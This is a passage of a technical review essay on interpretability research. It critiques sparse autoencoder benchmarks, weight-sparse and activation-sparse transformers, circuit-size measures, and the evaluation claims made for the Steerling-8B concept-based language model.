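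Randomising the SAE and randomising the model test different things. If a random SAE scores as well as a trained one on the same model, training the SAE has added nothing that the measure can detect. If an SAE scores as well on a random model as on a trained one, its latents may describe the text rather than anything the model has learned. The SAE may still be working perfectly in that case, because the structure it found came from the text.

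### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues took most of their tests from SAEBench, which researchers usually use to compare new SAE designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its measures. (Chanin helped to develop SAEBench.) They include causal editing, the interpretability score and two versions of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and a newer one with the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. The other two test what happens when latents are removed:

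- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the N latents that matter most to one probe and subtracts the average damage to the other probes from the damage to that one. If the "nurse" probe loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 5, the score is 0.15.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for instance with only male doctors, so that the probe can rely on gender. It removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back.

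Chanin first ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise from the test itself.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
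| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column says how far apart two SAEs have to be, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For 95% confidence, with s estimated from only five runs, one multiplies this by 2.78. For probing with 5 datasets, the result is

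2.78 × √2 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained SAE beat the frozen decoder on this kind of probing by 0.721 − 0.692 = 0.029. A single run of each could not have established that gap. Averaging over three seeds helped, but the difference still wasn't statistically significant. With 113 datasets, the threshold drops to 0.004, so that gap would have been easy to detect. These thresholds cover only the noise from testing one finished SAE, and retraining the same design with another seed adds more noise.

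Next, Chanin tested four SAEs repeatedly as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved during training, but with 500 latents removed, TPP and SCR both fell, as though the SAEs were getting worse. TPP rose during training when the test removed 10 latents or fewer. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even with 10 latents removed, its usual setting.

In a harder version of this test, Chanin compared four variants of one design, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction or how many latents were in use, two came from the 113-dataset probing test, and one was the causal editing score. Researchers who compare similar SAEs using one training run each may therefore be ranking them largely on differences caused by the seed.

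The last check used artificial activations, this time built from 16,384 planted features, many of which could occur only together with others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and correlated each benchmark's ranking with how closely the SAEs matched the planted directions. For features the SAEs could be expected to learn, the correlation for probing with 16 latents was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the task. For TPP at its usual setting, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked an SAE that Chanin had given the correct features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

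Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR, and considers the 113-dataset probing test the most reliable of the six. But on the artificial data, many SAEs exceeded 99% accuracy on the simplest probing tasks even though their dictionaries differed considerably in quality, so probing could hardly distinguish between the good ones.

### A weak measure or a useless method

When a random control does well, the SAE may have learned nothing of value, or the measure may be too crude to detect what it learned. Korznikov and colleagues favour neither explanation in general, and call their findings a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

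A less noticed experiment in Chanin's audit helps decide between these explanations. Chanin made two damaged versions of a good SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one, he shuffled the dictionary entries, so each latent still activated at the right times but added the wrong direction. The other was random throughout, with a threshold set to keep about as many latents active as in the original.

| | Good SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
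|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, original version, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113-dataset version, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE did worse on every measure, although the TPP gap is small compared with that test's noise. It lost 0.114 on the original probing test, close to the 0.118 that the frozen encoder lost in the other experiment. A random encoder therefore did noticeably worse than a trained one in two separate studies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training an SAE achieves nothing.

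The shuffled decoder is evidence of weak measures. Three of the six tests gave a ruined dictionary full marks, because they never use the decoder. Anyone who wants to claim that an SAE has found the right directions needs a test that does. Causal editing is one, and there the frozen decoder lost 0.166 on Gemma's middle layer. (SCR also detected both kinds of damage, even though it ranks working SAEs badly.)

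A crude measure cannot explain the failure to recover planted features, because the experimenters knew which features they had planted. That failure counts against the particular designs that failed, at least on data of that kind. SAEs also did worse than an ordinary probe at detecting harmful prompts, which is a weakness of the method on that task whatever a random SAE would have scored.

### Do higher interpretability scores make an SAE more useful?

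The interpretability score can at least distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one. Researchers also use it to choose between trained SAEs, on the assumption that latents people can describe are more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's interpretability score from SAEBench with its steering score from AxBench.

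The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, measured by Kendall's coefficient. This is the share of pairs that have the same order on both scores minus the share that have opposite orders. In about 65% of pairs drawn from the 90 SAEs, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with the most active latents.

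Wang and colleagues then chose the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. They report that the correlation between steering score and interpretability then fell to about zero (−0.069), and conclude that interpretability matters even less for the latents that steer best.

The calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the second correlation uses each SAE's percentage improvement instead of its new steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first improves by 200% and the second by 100%, but the second still steers better. More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher steering scores, so they had less room for a large percentage gain. The weak correlation of 0.298 better indicates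 whether an interpretable SAE will also be good at steering.

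## Weight-sparse transformers and the size of their circuits

An SAE gives a sparse description of a model whose own weights are dense. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the language model itself sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In their sparsest transformers, about 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then looked for circuits, small sets of internal units that are enough to reproduce one behaviour. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predict text equally well.

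Finding a circuit requires an external method, and Gao and colleagues used the same one on both kinds of model. The 16-fold gap in circuit size therefore comes from the models rather than from a better way of explaining them. Sparse models may compute things more simply, or the measure may only make them look simpler.

### Training and pruning

After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They start with a dense model and lower the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. The models are small, and most have eight layers. Their training data is Python code written by two versions of GPT-4.

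The circuits come from 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues learn an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers pass along. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data, whatever the input. This is mean ablation. The switches learn to minimise

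task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets the price of a node. Gao and colleagues then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. An edge is a nonzero weight between two surviving nodes, and their measure of interpretability is the geometric mean number of edges over the 20 tasks. Circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, whereas their ordinary average is 505, so one huge circuit doesn't dominate the score.

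### A circuit for closing quotes

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it performs the task almost perfectly. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a quote is there. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
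2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. The head therefore looks back at the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels involved have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model with 1,000 channels, a single neuron would have 1,000 incoming weights. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on the rest of the training data, where some but not all kept exactly the same meaning.

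### What the factor of 16 counts

Comparing models with equal pretraining loss rules out a performance gap like BagNet's. Gao and colleagues also tuned the pruning separately for every combination of model and task, with 256 trials each, so the dense models' worse results were not due to a lack of tuning.

However, the measure counts the weights between nodes, and training removed many of those weights. Suppose a circuit keeps 20 channels and 10 neurons that read from them. A dense model has 200 weights between these nodes, so the circuit has 200 edges. In a model that keeps one weight in ten, the same nodes would have about 20 edges if the surviving weights fell at random. The circuit would look ten times simpler even though it had the same number of nodes. A later post from the project, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, acknowledges that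 weight sparsity "naturally implies circuit sparsity" if one treats the neurons and residual channels as the features.

The pruning method adds to this advantage because it switches off only nodes, not individual edges. Every weight between two surviving nodes of a dense model therefore counts as an edge, even if it is close to zero and has no noticeable effect. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones, because the dense circuits have more weights to remove.

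Counting nodes avoids both problems. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories and measured circuits in nodes. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So counting edges doesn't fully explain the gap, although it may explain the factor of 16.

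The dense models also had to be explained in terms of their own neurons. Many researchers use SAEs or transcoders instead, because neurons in dense models often respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a small network that learns to imitate one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons) using features that are mostly inactive. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work on circuits built from such features, including an SAE study that needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. But they compare their own circuits only with those found by pruning dense models neuron by neuron, so the 16-fold gap doesn't show that their circuits beat the best external method.

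That objection may matter less than it seems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents. If so, using SAEs would not have made the dense circuits much smaller.

Comparing sparse and dense models at equal loss also leaves out the difference in computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more to train and run than dense models of similar ability, so the same amount could train a far better dense model. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the abilities of leading models, and they have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Within that range, making a model larger improves the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, while making it sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse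 predictions.

### An attack found by reading a circuit

Some of the evidence for sparse models doesn't depend on circuit size. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. They also worked out by hand how three circuits operate, spending about a day on each, though they chose these three for their apparent simplicity.

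One of the three circuits determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. As a made-up example, suppose the threshold is 0.15. A 10-token flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1, and a 10-token nested list with two averages 0.2. But a 40-token nested list with two averages only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

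The full, unpruned model wrongly predicted a single bracket on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability.

Correctly predicting the mistakes is better evidence than a small edge count, because nobody had used those mistakes to find the circuit. The success on dense models suggests that studying sparse models can teach people something about ordinary ones. It doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since other ways of counting brackets might also fail on long lists.

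The bracket circuit also shows how much work remains. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components that Gao and colleagues left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses an automated pipeline built on a language model to try to explain single weights over the whole training distribution, which is a harder problem.

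### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori found that pruning can produce a small, readable circuit that the original model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to complete a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The task is nonsense, but a circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit was larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but a method that revealed only the model's own mechanisms should not have found one.

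Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite of the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and it often found a circuit that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have relied on the same shortcut.

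Individual nodes also changed meaning. One node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) helps to explain how so few nodes can be enough. It divides a layer's activations by their overall size. If this size is 10 in the full model and pruning reduces it to 2, LayerNorm divides by 2 instead of 10, which makes the surviving nodes' contributions five times stronger. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Keeping the divisor fixed didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful, since those from the larger model generalised better but those from the smaller model generalised worse.

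Drori replaced switched-off nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation but, Drori suspects, less faithful ones. Drori's findings therefore don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. But those circuits also fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard. Among other things, it requires that an irrelevant node can take its value from any other input without harm. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found this much harder to achieve than mean ablation.

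Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. It remains unknown whether sparse models keep their advantage when the circuits have to be faithful. A reply to Drori's post proposes switching off randomly or adversarially chosen subsets of the unneeded nodes, instead of all of them at once, so that pruning can't exploit errors that happen to cancel out. Testing on models with planted mechanisms would be another check.

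### Vision transformers pruned after training

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) asked whether one can get simpler circuits with less compute by removing weights from an already trained model. Zhang used DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs, and a pruning method called Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of size and typical input. After removing 70% or 90% of the weights, Zhang finetuned the models to recover accuracy.

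Finetuning changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang's evaluation, called IMPACT, includes a dense model finetuned in the same way. It compares the models on their weights, neurons, SAE latents, circuits and attribution maps. The circuits cover 100 classes of image, and each has to reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image shows its class. Three rules make them comparable:

- The circuit has to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and not the correct labels.
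- LayerNorm may never divide by less than it does in the full model, so it can't amplify the surviving nodes as described above.
- All circuits for a class have to be equally faithful before their sizes count.

Fidelity here is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a circuit agrees with its model on 90% of images and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ among the models and trimmed every circuit to the smallest size that still reached it. For "American alligator", this reduced the dense model's circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

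The pruned models in this table learned from labels during finetuning:

| | Dense | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| κ with the LayerNorm limit, before trimming | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
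| κ without the limit, before trimming | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The pruned circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense ones. They would have had 3.3 and 10 times fewer if pruning had thinned out every part of the network equally, so the removal of weights everywhere accounts for the whole reduction. But the circuits contained more nodes. Across four pruned models, including two finetuned to imitate the dense model instead of learning from labels, the circuits' share of all nodes was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher, or roughly 420 to 620 extra nodes on top of about 11,000.

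The finetuned dense model separates the effect of finetuning from that of pruning. In a comparison of three models at the same fidelity, finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Without this control, the full 0.83-point increase (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding) would have looked like an effect of pruning.

No variation of the test showed a statistically clear reduction in nodes, but the evidence that circuits grew is less certain. Pruned models are fragile: after mean ablation of a random 10% of nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% model in the table kept 50%, and the 90% model kept 2%. Circuits found by mean ablation may therefore need extra nodes just to keep a fragile model working. When Zhang instead gave removed nodes their activations from other images, circuits still grew in the 70% model tested, but not clearly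 in the 90% one.

Zhang also tested whether the model relies on the circuits. Removing 70% of the weights without any finetuning made the model much less confident in the right classes. Restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of that drop, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore contain much of what the model uses to recognize each class.

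The finetuned control matters even more for other measures. One score measures how well the neurons most important to a class distinguish it from other classes. It was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in the dense model that was only finetuned, and 0.791 in the model pruned to 70% and finetuned. Finetuning therefore caused the drop that would otherwise have been blamed on pruning, and pruning, if anything, offset part of it. The control also matters for attribution maps. After pruning, the model's confidence fell faster both when the pixels marked by the maps were deleted and when random pixels were. The maps' advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.01 in the 90% model, so the faster fall is not evidence that the maps improved.

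None of this refutes Gao and colleagues. DeiT-III learned its computation with all its weights available, and pruning removed connections only afterwards. A model trained under a tight limit on weights has to work with few connections from the start. Zhang suggests this explanation but did not test it by training the same transformer with sparse weights from scratch. The two studies also differ in sparsity, kind of data and task complexity, since recognising an alligator is probably more complex than matching a quotation mark.

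The results do undermine the edge count as evidence, because a circuit can lose nearly 90% of its weights while its number of nodes goes up slightly. The missing limit on LayerNorm may matter too. Without it, the dense circuits lost much more fidelity than those of the 90% models, which made pruned circuits look smaller. Gao and colleagues used a similar normalisation step. If the same bias affected their models, it would have exaggerated the 16-fold gap, but nobody has measured this.

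### Sparse activations and sparse attention

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, make activations sparse instead of weights. In every layer except the last two, the model keeps only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations, much as a TopK SAE does. Because the sparse features are the model's own activations, there is no reconstruction error, and researchers can follow the same feature through training. SAEs trained separately at each stage would not necessarily learn matching latents. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues traced how one unit came to respond to the word "work", first in the lower layers and later in nearly all of them.

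Takahashi and colleagues describe the result as comparable to SAEs in interpretability. Their main measurement, however, compares the TopK models with the neurons of ordinary models, not with SAEs. It uses the entropy of each unit's activation across tokens, which is low when a unit responds to few tokens. The entropy was 6 to 7 in the TopK models and 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers of the ordinary ones. Setting small activations to zero lowers the entropy even if a unit still responds most strongly to the same words, so the TopK design directly improves the score. Applying the same cut-off to the ordinary models' neurons would show how much of the difference comes from training.

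The models also weren't equally good. These are the results for models with 24 layers, where lower perplexity means better prediction of text and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions:

| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2,048 channels | 9.33 | 64.1% |
| TopK, 2,048 channels | 11.63 | 32.6% |
| Ordinary, 1,024 channels | 11.76 | 56.3% |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracy differences for the larger model as "just a few points", but the TopK model loses 31 points on ARC-Easy. The ordinary model with half as many channels predicts text about as well as the large TopK model, so the entropy comparison would be fairer between those two.

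Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, came much closer to matching the models. They started from finished models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, and added a gate to every attention link between two tokens. Training then closed as many gates as possible while holding the loss near a target:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

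The original loss was 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.25 for OLMo, and the target τ was 3.50 and 2.29, respectively. Only 0.22% of GPT-2's attention links and 0.44% of OLMo's stayed active.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the fewest attention components that explain 90% of the model's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. The sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links and 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads. The drop in links is weak evidence that the computation became more concentrated, because the penalty removed links directly. The drop in heads is better evidence, since the penalty did not target them. On one copying task, the number of heads needed in GPT-2 fell from 61 to 9, and most of those 9 visibly attended to the token they had to copy.

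They also trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how features influence each other. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a typical influence. This partly fills a gap left by Gao and colleagues by showing that sparsity in the model can also help someone who uses learned features instead of raw neurons. But they compared the sparse version with the original GPT-2, not with a copy finetuned without the penalty, as Zhang did, so the reported gain includes any effect of the extra training.

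### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, on colons in Python code, had a weaker effect.

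Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. Their external method, SWD, approximates a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from the few inputs where the column is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where the row is nonzero. Researchers can rank these units by their effect on a task and ablate them one at a time, as they can with neurons or latents.

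Yan and colleagues tested SWD by replacing one matrix in GPT-2 and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion weights. They compared it with transcoders and with VPD, another way of splitting up a model's weights, and matched the models' losses before pruning to within 0.001. SWD gave circuits with fewer edges at the same level of sufficiency or necessity, and it needed less than 1% as much training data as the other methods.

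Matching the loss makes this comparison fair in one respect, but the edge count favours SWD, as it favours sparse models, because SWD directly limits the number of nonzero weights. A transcoder limits how many features are active at once and leaves each feature connected to nearly everything. As a control, Yan and colleagues also split the GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors, which needed more edges than SWD. This shows that sparse connections are responsible for SWD's low edge count, but that result was almost certain because SWD limits connections by design. Their finding that SWD also needs fewer units is more informative.

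They also compared SWD with sparse training on all of GPT-2 Small. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices raised the loss to 3.90, and finetuning the surviving weights lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with sparse weights reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights. SWD used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, and sparse training used 2.9 billion.

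On two of four tasks, SWD's circuits and the sparse model's were about equally small. On the other two, ablating the sparse model's circuit had almost no effect or even improved its score, while SWD's circuits still worked. These failures may be due more to this particular sparse model than to sparse training, since it was trained on 2.9 billion tokens and may never have learned those tasks properly. Its weights were also only about 68% zeros, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and it lacked their limit on activations. At moderate sparsity, then, someone who already has a dense model can get circuits about as small as those from sparse training, at least on two simple tasks, without training a new model.

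## Steerling-8B and measures that only its own design can be scored on

Sparse weights can make a model's parts easier to trace, but someone still has to work out what each part means. Guide Labs instead drew up a list of named concepts first, then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to express its predictions in terms of them. The company released the model in February 2026 and a full paper in August. Guide Labs argues that this design succeeds where probes, SAEs and attribution maps fail. However, the paper's four measures of interpretability describe parts that only the company's own models have, and it reports no external method's score on any of them.

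### A prediction written as a sum of concepts

People can't label as much text as a language model needs, so Madsen and colleagues used other models. One language model tagged 44 million short passages. The team grouped the 14 million different tags into clusters, and the same model named each cluster. After removing poor clusters and merging duplicates, they had 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text, passage by passage.

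Steerling is a diffusion model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing the next one. Its layers turn each position into a list of numbers h, the hidden state. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer, which computes a logit for every possible token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts. The second, û, does the same for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which form during training without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

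logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the output layer's list of weights for y. To use invented numbers, if the concept of tenancy law has an activation of 0.9 and its vector multiplied by the weights for "lease" gives 3, the concept adds 2.7 to the logit of "lease". At most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active at each position in the finished model.

This sum is exact only because ε equals h − k̂ − û. As Madsen and colleagues note, the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are, so random vectors would also give an exact sum. Fitting an SAE to an ordinary model's last hidden state and keeping the reconstruction error as a residual would likewise split every logit exactly into latents, a constant and an error. If Steerling's explanations are better, the reason has to be its training, which randomly drops some of the residual and often feeds the true labels into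 the sum, so that the output depends on the concepts.

The part that detects labelled concepts is also a familiar design. In the paper's account of computing costs, it is a single matrix followed by σ, which amounts to 33,732 linear probes. Unlike ordinary probes, these train together with the network and change it.

### The case against external methods

Madsen and colleagues argue that standard training rewards only prediction, so it does not push a model to develop the structure that external methods are used to find. They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. It has to predict what happens when someone alters the model or its input, and the alteration has to be of a kind included in the model's training. In their view, SAEs fail the first condition because a latent can help to reconstruct an activation without causing anything, and methods that blank out parts of the input fail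 the second because the model was not trained on blanked inputs. Adebayo, the company's chief executive, compares external interpretability to reading tea leaves in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026).

These arguments show that external methods come without a guarantee, but not that they do worse. Madsen and colleagues accept that each method could succeed in principle. They and Adebayo also write that random SAEs match trained ones, which overstates the mixed results of Korznikov and colleagues. Another complaint is that SAEs trained with different random seeds find different latents. Steerling's discovered concepts also form without labels, so they may have the same problem, and the Steerling paper doesn't report a second training run to check.

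Steerling uses an external method, Integrated Gradients, for one of its own explanations, which shows which words of a prompt mattered. The neutral starting point is the mask token, a good choice because it appeared throughout the model's training. The ordinary diffusion models in the same paper were also trained with the mask token, so Integrated Gradients should have the same advantage on them.

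### Four measures and the training behind them

These are the results for Steerling-8B after mid-training, a shorter second stage on selected data:

| Measure | Better if | Role in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | training loss | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | training loss | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution | higher | driven up by a third loss | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | higher | no direct training at first | 3.770 |

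**Concept loss** compares the model's concepts with the labels. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its probabilities k₁ to kₜ for the individual tokens:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₜ)

If the label y is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, the loss is the average over all concepts of

−[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

A score as low as 0.002 can be easy to reach, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In one test, the labelling model assigned 4.93 million labels to 597,000 passages, or about 8.3 each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8.3/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023. If the validation text has a similar number of labels, the published figure doesn't show that Steerling does better than that model. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B*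 (2026), gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting labelled concepts in held-out text, far above the 50% expected from guessing. A probe on an ordinary model could be scored on the same test, but the post gives no score for one.

**Independence loss** checks whether the labelled and discovered parts carry overlapping information:

‖ÛᵀK̂‖² / (d²(m − 1))

K̂ and Û are tables of the two parts for m tokens, with the average of each column subtracted, and d is the length of the hidden state. A lower value means less linear overlap, but the value also depends on scale. Halving every number in Û would cut the value to a quarter without making the two parts any less correlated. The measure is undefined for a probe or an ordinary SAE, because neither divides the hidden state into a labelled and an unlabelled part.

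**Concept contribution** is the concepts' share of the total size of the three terms in the logit:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the true labels leave unexplained, which shrinks ε and raises this score. The score counts discovered and labelled concepts equally, so the labelled concepts could account for most of the 0.876 or very little of it. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the score is 10/11, or 0.91, although the concepts cancel out and the whole logit comes from the residual. Without a residual, any model would score 1.0 by construction, even if its concepts were meaningless.

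**Known concept alignment** is the best evidence of the four because none of the losses in the main stage of training links a concept directly to particular words. The measure multiplies a concept's vector by the output layer's weights to find the tokens the concept promotes most. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens match the concept's name and description.

Mid-training did add such a link, using a loss that rewarded the model for putting probability on words typical of a concept injected into it. But this training ran only in short phases, and alignment was already 3.73 before it began, so the loss can't explain much of the final 3.77. Feeding in the true labels mattered far more. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, alignment rose to about 3.7 when training kept using the true labels half the time, but leveled off near 2.6 when their use fell to zero.

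The judge is not fully independent, because the same language model, Mistral Small, tagged the passages, named the concepts and rated the alignment. The score of 3.77 is also hard to interpret without knowing how the model rates a concept's words against another concept's name.

### Removing the residual

Soon after the release, a critic in an online discussion described Steerling as a diffusion model with something like an SAE in front of its output layer. The critic objected that training a model to activate labelled concepts might make it look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions. The worry is reasonable because the three parts always add up to h. The network could in principle activate the "tenancy law" concept to satisfy the concept loss while the residual cancelled its effect.

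The company's best answer is an experiment in the release post, where deleting the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on performance on several standard benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the contribution score, because without the residual the output does depend on the concepts. The cancellation in the example above would show up as a large change.

Even so, the test leaves all the discovered concepts in place, and they could account for most of the answers. A more direct test would delete only the labelled concepts and compare the damage with that from deleting random vectors of the same size. A labelled concept can also influence the output for reasons its name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, which would make its label misleading even though its contribution would be numerically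 correct.

The residual seems to matter more during training. An earlier version of the design (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*) had no separate residual in its formula, and its accuracy was close to that of ordinary models. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without one, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual. Perhaps the network needs it early on, while its concepts are still unreliable, and much less later.

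### Capability has a control group

The paper's comparison of capability is much fairer. Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. The models in each pair have the same training data, the same optimiser, and the same design up to the module, so any difference in how well they predict text comes from the module or from the computing power and parameters it uses.

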